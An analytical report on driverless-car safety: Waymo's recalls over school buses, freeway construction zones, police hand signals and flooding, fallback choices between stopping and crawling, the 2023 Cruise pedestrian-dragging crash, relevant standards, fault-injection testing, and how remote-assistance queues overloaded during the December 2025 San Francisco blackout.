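On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. Query RQ26006 covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

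A majority of the incidents came after the repair, which shows that it was incomplete. This doesn't show whether the repair made incidents less frequent, because much more time has passed since the repair than before it. About eight weeks separate the first known case from the end of the rollout, and there have been roughly 35 weeks of school since. If the repair had changed nothing, and equally many Waymo cars had kept meeting school buses, about 80% of the incidents would have come afterwards. A share of 60% would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about two thirds, and a share of 90% would mean that it had doubled.

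Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is reasonable evidence of progress, because at the autumn 2025 rate the company would have received more than 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation, often on a bus camera, and pursue it. Waymo's statement also suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after the repair.

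### Closed freeway lanes

When road crews close a freeway lane with signs and a line of cones, the lane may still look drivable, and a map made before the work began will show it as open.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's list of the times its cars entered freeway construction zones in spring 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the later recall documents that give the autumn figures.

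| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | A car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Cars did the same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 25 June | | Waymo began returning to freeways with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars were involved in closed-lane incidents |
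| 9 November | 3 | Further closed-lane incidents |

In Phoenix the road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have sent the details to its cars. It restricted freeway driving until it had arranged for better information about closures. This did not prevent a failure in the Bay Area a month later, when cars crossed from an open lane into a closed one. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation is plausible because a planner that scores paths partly by collision risk will tend to favour an empty lane, and a closed lane is often empty.

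Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that the car sped up when there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on 19 May and decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June. It had no remedy yet, so NHTSA recorded the freeway restriction as an interim measure. On 16 June, Waymo began releasing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, slowed the car when it might be inside one, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed how it handles closures announced in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo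 says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that the return began in Phoenix on 29 July. The later date may refer to rides with paying passengers.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The patrol was running what Californians call a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while a crew further ahead clears debris or deals with an accident. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break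 when he first encountered one, but he guessed that the officer swerving in front of him wanted him to stay back. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder, and several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed with the rest of the traffic. The patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

The Department of Motor Vehicles issued California's freeway ban on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It could limit the ban to freeways because rules it adopted in April allow targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. The department noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. It will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo's own nationwide halt does not cover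 tests, which continue on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed a recall on 19 November covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. As in June, it filed before it had a remedy, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one.

It is hard to say how much the June software helped. There were 13 known incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but nobody outside Waymo can calculate a rate without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. None of the listed incidents happened between the return to freeways and 1 October. The software may have handled the closures the cars met during the summer, or Waymo may have reviewed only incidents from October onwards. Either way, California found cars among the cones again within months of accepting a set of corrections.

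### The hidden officer

The collision that led to the hand-signal recall happened on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarise Waymo's account. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

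The car behaved as if the officer's order had ended when its sensors lost sight of her. A human driver who saw an officer raise a hand and then disappear behind a lorry would assume that the order still applied, and would wait until she waved them on. The software needed to remember the signal and require a new one before letting the car move.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September, four months after the collision. It finished on 6 November, and the recall followed two weeks later, partly because the company and NHTSA had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. Neither account mentions other collisions of this kind. It is also unknown how often Waymo's cars have moved off when an officer was hidden from view without hitting anything, so even a year without such a collision after the update would be hard to interpret.

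### Do the repairs generalise?

A stop arm, a row of cones and a raised hand all temporarily suspend the normal traffic rules, even though the map still shows an open lane and the traffic light may still be green. Waymo's rule of treating unlit traffic lights as four-way stops covers a similar situation, but that rule is fairly easy to write because a dark signal calls for the same response every time. The meaning of an officer's gesture depends on whom she is facing and what she signalled a moment ago. The traffic break on Interstate 280 involved no cones, and the closure moved along the road with the patrol cars.

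At the school buses and at the junction, the cars often obeyed at first but left too soon because they did not correctly identify when the temporary rule ended. On the freeways, they drove into places that were already closed. Better memory for an officer's signals would not help a car that fails to recognise cones. Not all of Waymo's recalls involve temporary rules. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the company's May 2026 recall of cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

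In the simulated roadworks described earlier, the rule-based planner that Ghosh and colleagues tested collided in only 2.2% of scenes but left the permitted area in 27%, even with perfect information about its surroundings. A system can evidently be good at avoiding objects but bad at recognising where it is allowed to drive. Waymo's record on freeways looks similar, with many entries into closed lanes and no reported crashes there.

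Whether a repair generalises depends on what counts as the same fault. For the school buses, Waymo corrected one cause, but the January case shows that another could produce the same violation. The repair arguably held but was too narrow. The June freeway software is more worrying because cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn even though it addressed recognition, priorities, speed and remote help together. If those cars failed to recognise unfamiliar layouts of cones, Waymo is repairing variants one at a time, which is the slow process Koopman predicts in his heavy-tail argument. If they all failed because of one remaining bug, the next update may stop the failures.

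Outsiders cannot yet tell these apart. They would need to know the cause of each incident that followed a repair, which NHTSA is trying to establish for the school bus incidents through its recall query. Until the results are out, the evidence favours the view that Waymo's repairs fix the pattern the company has identified but help less with similar ones. This view rests on only two repairs that are old enough to judge, both by Waymo.

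### Are these just ordinary defects?

It is largely right to read this record as a list of ordinary software faults that Waymo finds and corrects, with hardly anyone hurt. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault it described or from the closed-lane incidents of the autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road. People also make these mistakes. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and the company believes its updated cars do better. On Oltorf Street in Austin that January, five of the six drivers who passed the bus were human.

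Updates also reach a driverless fleet much faster than garage repairs reach privately owned cars. Waymo needed twelve days to correct more than 3,000 vehicles in November 2025. A human driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus may become more careful, but other drivers learn nothing from it.

The lack of injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were few incidents. By the rule of three from the previous section, eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision are roughly compatible, at the 95% level, with a true risk of up to about 24% per incident. Adding the thirteen spring entries in the June recall report, which also mentions no collisions, lowers that limit to about 12%. Even this is optimistic, because several cars often entered on the same day, perhaps at the same closure, and similar events provide less information than independent ones. The real risk may be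 far lower, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding objects. But people working behind cones rely on traffic staying out, and the cars were driving at speed.

These faults were correctable, but a company that updates its software often will sometimes introduce a new fault along with an improvement. The school-bus fault appeared because Waymo had changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The harm is small if the company notices such a fault quickly. Finding the cause of this one took about a month, while the first update for the hidden-officer fault came four months after the collision.

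The view that these are ordinary defects describes the harm so far well, but it does not explain why two of the three series of incidents continued after the repair. This view and the more worried one predict different things for the next year. If these are ordinary defects, freeway incidents should become rare per mile once Waymo returns to freeways, and school-bus violations should stay near zero through a full school year, including in cities where Waymo has only just arrived.

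### What about other companies?

All three series concern Waymo, but this doesn't show that its competitors handle these situations better, because Waymo has by far the largest known fleet and so meets more of them. Austin and Atlanta schools recorded 25 violations when about 3,000 Waymo cars were on the road. If Zoox's 100 or so vehicles had the same fault and each met school buses as often, we would expect about one violation. A clean record for Zoox would therefore be almost no evidence that its cars handle school buses better.

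Tesla's fleet is large enough for a comparison, but too little information about it is public. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but the article gives no findings. Recalls are also a poor basis for comparison, because a company that files one whenever it finds a pattern will look worse than a company that quietly changes its software, even if their cars drive equally well.

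Most of these events do not appear in the federal crash reports, because a car that passes a school bus or drives behind a row of cones without touching anything has not crashed. Company monitoring, press reports and cameras on the buses revealed the school-bus cases. Millions of people saw the Interstate 280 incident because somebody filmed it. In a city whose buses have no cameras, the same violations by any operator could go unrecorded. Baidu and Pony AI run most of their cars in China, where they do not file the American recall reports from which most of Waymo's record comes.

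California may soon provide more even-handed evidence. Its April 2026 rules also allow police to cite any company for its cars' traffic violations. If the state published those citations with the miles each fleet had driven, researchers could compare how often different operators' cars break a temporary rule, at least when an officer sees the violation.

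## What should a single car do when it no longer knows what to do?

However well companies repair known faults, a driverless car will sometimes meet a situation its software cannot handle, or lose a sensor mid-trip. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights as typical fallback behaviours. They rest on the assumption that a car is less likely to have an accident if it moves less. That is often true, but in San Francisco in 2023 a car pulled over with an injured woman trapped underneath it, and in San Antonio in 2026 another car slowed down for flood water, drove into it and ended up in a creek.

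### The ladder of fallback actions

The options form a rough ladder, with the most demanding at the top.

| Action | What must still work | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits, such as a lower speed | Steering, brakes, motor, enough sensors for that speed, and a correct diagnosis of the fault | The fault is worse than the software has estimated |
| Ask remote assistance | Radio link, cameras, power | A late or wrong answer, while the car waits in a bad place |
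| Leave at the next exit | Steering, brakes, motor, sensors ahead and to the sides, map or lane detection | Minutes among fast traffic in a weakened state |
| Pull over | Steering, brakes, some motor power, sensors that cover the area close to the car | Hitting something beside or under the car, or stopping somewhere unsafe |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and power for the hazard lights | Other vehicles hit the car or cannot get past it |

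A car can ask for help at almost any step on the ladder, including while it is driving slowly or after it has stopped. Stopping in the lane is the last resort because it needs the least equipment, but on a freeway it leaves the car in the worst place to stop.

What a car can still do depends on what went wrong. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a car to abandon its trip, including flash ice, a lost radio link, an internal power failure and passengers who interfere with the controls. A car without a radio link can't call for help. In a sudden fog bank, the brakes and steering still work, but the sensors may not detect the shoulder.

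### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Many machines are fail-safe, meaning that switching them off leaves them in a safe state. A lift that loses power, for example, clamps its brakes and stays where it is. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* (Zarrouki, Klös and colleagues, 2019) points out that shutting down is not acceptable for a car on a motorway. Such a car has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, until it reaches a safe place.

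This requires redundancy, meaning spare systems that can do the same job. Suppose a braking system fails once in 10,000 trips. With a second, independent system, both fail on the same trip only once in 100 million. But if a common-cause failure, such as a short circuit in a shared power supply, disables both once in a million trips, they fail together about 100 times as often from that cause as from independent faults. A third identical system on the same supply would hardly help. Kröger and Brettin therefore recommend that the spares differ in design. They cite the nuclear industry, which found that adding copies of a safety system was not enough, and that emergency diesel generators, for example, should differ in design.

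Zarrouki and colleagues developed such a system for a one-eighth-scale model car. The car normally measures its motion with a wheel sensor. If that fails, it uses an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration, and if that fails too, it estimates its speed from the motor's electrical readings. Each substitute is less precise, so the controller assumes a longer reaction time and keeps a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. For a full-size car at 25 metres per second, an extra half-second of reaction time adds 12.5 metres to the gap.

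The researchers tested their controller in simulation, and their results depend heavily on their assumption that the car always detects its own failures.

### Stop or crawl?

In an invented example, a car on a freeway with no shoulder loses its main lidar shortly before an exit. If it stops in its lane, other traffic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it each minute. A recovery crew needs 20 minutes to arrive, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If the car crawls to the exit on its remaining sensors, the total risk is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Crawling is about forty times safer, and stopping would be safer only if the crew could arrive in under 30 seconds.

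Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, makes a similar argument in Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017). If a car normally has one incident per million miles and becomes 100 times less safe after a failure, driving it another quarter of a mile carries the same risk as 25 miles of normal driving, which people accept every day. He thinks a car without lidar could usually get off the road using its cameras and radar, though he would never allow driving in a state that is actually dangerous.

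Stopping can be safer than crawling when the car can't tell whether its remaining sensors are sound. Suppose that crawling with faulty sensors ends in a crash 20% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the remaining sensors are faulty, the risk of crawling is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, the same as for stopping. The car should stop if the chance of faulty sensors is higher than that.

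The car could also stop, ask a remote assistant to compare the camera images with what the software has detected, and then decide. The last column of the table assumes that this takes one minute and that the assistant is always right.

| Chance that the remaining sensors are faulty | Stop and wait | Crawl at once | Ask first, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.33% |
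| 20% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.52% |

Asking first is better than crawling at once unless the car is almost certain that its sensors work. Asking first also tolerates a fair amount of human error. In the bottom row, if the assistant wrongly approved a faulty car one time in ten, the risk would rise from 0.52% to about 0.9%, which is still less than half the risk of waiting for the crew.

If traffic on a quiet city street hits a stopped car only once in 100,000 minutes, a 20-minute wait carries a 0.02% risk of a crash. Stopping is then less likely to end in a crash than crawling, which carries a 0.05% risk even with perfect sensors. These figures treat all crashes as equal, but a lorry that hits a stationary car at 65 mph will probably do more damage than a car that scrapes a barrier at walking pace, unless the crawling car hits a person.

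Moving a stopped car can also be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin mention that the remote operator could lose the connection during the move, a damaged car could swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse, and nearby drivers who expect the car to stay put could be confused when it moves.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The worst known failure of a fallback action involved a car operated by Cruise, which filed two investigation reports with California's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise hired both firms, and Smith (2024) notes that its parent company, General Motors (GM), was also a Quinn Emanuel client, so the reports are only partly independent.

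At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and its left front wheel ran over her.

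The car then stopped. If it had stayed there, the case would probably have been treated as a hit-and-run by the Nissan's driver. Instead, it started moving again after about a twentieth of a second and dragged the woman 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced the movement to two errors. After a collision, the software inferred the point of impact from the objects it had tracked just beforehand. The lidar sensors could make out only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to move to the outermost lane and stop after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. If the software had correctly identified either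 the impact or the lane edge, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

The car stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without the apparent fault, the car could have driven up to 100 feet.

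It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concluded that it may not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, citing Exponent's own calculations, replies that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She landed about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. Stopping from that speed at 0.8 g, which is hard braking, takes about 4.3 metres. The brakes therefore had to take effect within roughly a quarter of a second, which is too fast for a person but just about possible for a computer.

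There is no such doubt about the dragging. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and should not move until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. In this case, ten seconds would probably have been enough for someone to see what had happened.

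The people in the system also made mistakes. The remote staff described the crash as minor, and as far as the reports show, nobody at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander did. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff briefed regulators that day by playing a video of the whole event, often over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone.

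California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance programme.

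### When the stopped car blocks a fire engine

Cruise had reasons to want its cars out of the way quickly. Koopman suggests that its designers may have favoured moving at once because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticised for stopping and blocking traffic. San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about cars interfering with emergency crews, and in August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger.

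A single stopped robotaxi can block an emergency vehicle. On a residential street with five metres between the rows of parked cars, a robotaxi two metres wide leaves at most three metres if it stops tight against one side, which is just enough for a fire engine about 2.5 metres wide. If it stops in the middle, it leaves only 1.5 metres on each side and the engine cannot pass. On the night of the San Francisco crash, Cruise's roadside staff took 10 to 15 minutes to arrive, which is far too long for an ambulance crew to wait with a patient who is not breathing.

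The risk calculation for stopping therefore has to include people who are far from the car. A planner that considers only the car's own chance of a collision will rate a narrow, quiet street highly as a place to stop, even if stopping there puts people elsewhere at risk.

A rule of always clearing the road, or of never moving, would have bad results in one of these cases. A more sensible rule is for the car to stay put after hitting anything its software cannot identify, until a person has looked, and otherwise to avoid stopping where other vehicles cannot get past. Emergency crews also need a quick way to reach someone who can move the car. At the San Francisco crash, crews spoke to Cruise's remote staff through the car and asked them to keep it still while the crews freed the woman. Crews stuck behind a robotaxi could use the same link to have it moved. Since July 2026, California law has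 required operators to provide such a voice link and an emergency telephone line, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request.

### San Antonio, April 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city earlier that month.

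Unlike the Cruise car, this one detected the danger but still chose the wrong action. Waymo doesn't explain why. Slowing down is often a good compromise when a system is unsure, because it makes any impact gentler and gives the sensors more time to distinguish, for example, a shadow from a fallen tyre. It helps less with water, because the depth is hard to judge from the surface even close up, and a car that enters slowly can float just as easily. The sensible choices were to cross, if the water was very probably shallow, or to stop short and turn round. Stopping on a 40 mph road in heavy rain is also dangerous, and the planner may have given that danger too much weight.

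Waymo restricted its service the same day. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did not change how a car responds to water. The final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing it.

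Two weeks after the filing, on 20 May, a storm hit Atlanta and another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo halted its service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and San Antonio had been on pause since late April, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Atlanta flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued any alert. Forecasts can come too late to keep a car out of trouble, and the car then has to cope with the flood. When the AJC asked what a car would do about a burst water main, Waymo did not answer (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

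Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in a Waymo that got stuck three times during that storm. First it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed and sat there for five to ten minutes. Finally it took the right-hand lane under a bridge, where the water was deeper, although cars in the left-hand lane were getting through. The 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

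If her account is right, the second incident differs from the one in San Antonio, because a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised it at all. A rule to stop for deep water would not have helped. The church car park illustrates a warning in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well.

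### What rules and standards require

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning parts or software, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The San Francisco crash falls mostly under ISO 21448, because Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe, including when parts of it fail.

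European Union rules require a car to recognise its own limits and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. According to Kröger and Brettin, it may leave that condition only after its self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause has gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved before the car resumes, so a car that had stopped for a cloudburst could restart itself under the EU rule but not under the standard. In Germany, a remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes and can suggest another. In Switzerland, a driver has to move the car away in person if the system cannot.

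UN Regulation 157 covers motorway systems that can hand control back to a human driver. If the human doesn't respond, the car must switch on its hazard lights and stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 160 metres. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard, that cars be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and leaves most of the detail to later regulations. US federal policy has relied on voluntary self-assessment, so NHTSA mostly acts through recalls after something has gone wrong. California requires companies to certify that their driverless cars can reach a minimal risk condition.

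Kröger and Brettin find that the European and US federal rules, and the ISO standards, barely cover what should happen after the car has stopped. They worked through five of their causes in two workshops with up to eight participants, asking at each step what could go right or wrong. In most of the sequences the car stopped safely, but in some it would have kept driving and broken traffic rules or exceeded its own design limits. A safe shoulder could also become unsafe as traffic changed. This is structured expert judgement about privately owned cars, with no field data, but the gap they identify matches the San Francisco case, where the harm came after the first stop.

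Their boldest suggestion is that a car should stay out of any place where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive there perfectly well. That would rule out many bridges and tunnels without a shoulder and, in bad weather, some roads that are fine when dry. Operators would lose a lot of territory, but they would also have to work out where each car could stop before sending it into an area.

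### Breaking the car on purpose

Engineers can test fallback behaviour by fault injection: deliberately causing a failure and recording how the rest of the system responds. They could simulate the left turn from the first section and cut the main lidar when the car is halfway across, then repeat the turn with the lidar frozen on its last image, or with every object shifted by a metre. The frozen image is the harder test because the data still look normal. They would record whether the car detected the fault, how long it took, where it stopped, and what would have happened if it had stayed there for 20 minutes.

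Templeton argues that developers should test the failure of every part, or even of every combination of parts, in simulation and, where possible, in reality. A system with 30 critical parts has 30 possible single failures, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Testing every pair in 100 traffic situations would take 43,500 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a test track.

Testing errors in pairs matters because the dragging in San Francisco apparently needed two at once. A test with only the lane edge mislabelled on the map would have shown the car stopping in a slightly odd place. If the car had only misjudged the direction of the impact, it would probably have stayed put.

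No component was broken in that crash, so a test programme that only switched components off would have missed the problem. Testers can instead inject the symptom rather than the cause. For example, they can delete a pedestrian from the car's list of objects half a second before an impact, then check whether the car moves. They don't have to decide whether glare, a blocked sensor or a second vehicle made her disappear.

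## What happens when a whole fleet meets the same trouble at once?

Waymo says that during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, each of its cars handled the dark traffic lights roughly as intended, but together they sent more requests for confirmation than remote staff could answer in time. Tests that break one car at a time would probably have missed this problem.

### The evening of the blackout

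A fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility, cut power to about a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's account comes mainly from its reply to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators (Waymo, 2026). The city's account comes partly from text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit republished its story as *CA* (2026). All the times below come from these two sources, except the time of the public announcement, which comes from Mission Local (2025).

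| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts bringing cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:46 pm | Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
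| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| Shortly after 7 pm | Waymo announces the suspension |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well. The cars also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer in what the regulator defines as a stoppage, meaning the car could not proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld this number as a trade secret. Waymo released it three weeks later.

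Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so the county transportation authority, SFCTA, can't be right that more than 1,500 stalled. It seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

SFCTA also reports at least 63 cases where someone had to retrieve a car by hand. This matches Waymo's filing, since slightly less than 4% of 1,593 is 63. But Waymo's count includes cars parked out of the flow of traffic, so fewer than 63 were blocking a road.

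The evidence on emergency vehicles is thinner. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation itself. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* also gives the 40-minute figure, but it summarises a Fast Company investigation that relied on government records, so this is probably the same claim. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which emergency staff had moved its cars, and that it could not speculate about the crews' experience. In that filing it neither confirmed nor disputed the city's figure of 40 minutes. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, argued on behalf of the city's emergency departments that preparing for future emergencies mattered more than precise attribution.

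The city and Waymo also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo also blamed the slow answers on the hotline on the surge in requests from its cars.

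The mobile network's role is still unclear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks and that outside experts suspected the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the same possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled it speculation. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, and its answer to the regulator's question about causes doesn't mention the network. The figures fit Waymo's explanation somewhat better, because remote staff can't release a car that is cut off, and nearly all of these cars eventually drove on. However, a slow or patchy connection would have lengthened each exchange and made the backlog worse.

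Tesla (2026) told the commission that its ride-hailing cars finished every trip that day without interruption. Each car had a human driver at the wheel supervising the automation, so this mostly shows that a person in the car can get through a dark junction without calling for help.

### How the queue fails

For one car, a confirmation request is a sensible precaution, because dark signals are rare on an ordinary day and a signal that looks dark may be a lit one that the cameras can't make out. A 30-second delay while a person checks is a minor drawback for that car, but all the cars share the people who answer these requests.

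In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 cars and 40 agents on duty, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour. That makes 500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps about 8 agents busy. The other 32 are idle and could seem unnecessary.

Then the power fails, and each car sends a request after every 5 minutes of driving. The 40 agents can clear 80 requests a minute, so with 1,000 cars taking turns, each car gets an answer once every 12.5 minutes (1,000/80). It drives for 5 of those minutes and waits for the other 7.5, so about 600 cars are standing still at any moment, many of them at the front of a junction. Keeping up would take at least 91 agents, and in practice more, because requests arrive in bunches.

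| Driving time between requests | Agents needed | Standing time per request, with 40 agents | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 30 seconds | 24 |
| 12 minutes | 40 | 30 seconds | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 2.5 minutes | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 91 | 7.5 minutes | 600 |

Requests can become almost five times as frequent before anybody waits longer than usual, but any further increase lengthens the queue. A company that has coped well with several small outages may therefore be close to the limit without knowing it. Waymo says its confirmation policy dates from its early deployment and worked during smaller outages.

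A real queue also makes itself longer, because stopped cars cause congestion and agents take longer to answer when they have to judge a congested junction on a screen. If each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, the 40 agents clear only 40 requests a minute, and about 800 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

Long waits also weaken the case for asking at all. In the earlier example, a car loses its lidar on a freeway and has a 10% chance of further faults. Asking first carries a 0.33% risk of a crash if the answer takes one minute, and about 1% if it takes 7.5 minutes.

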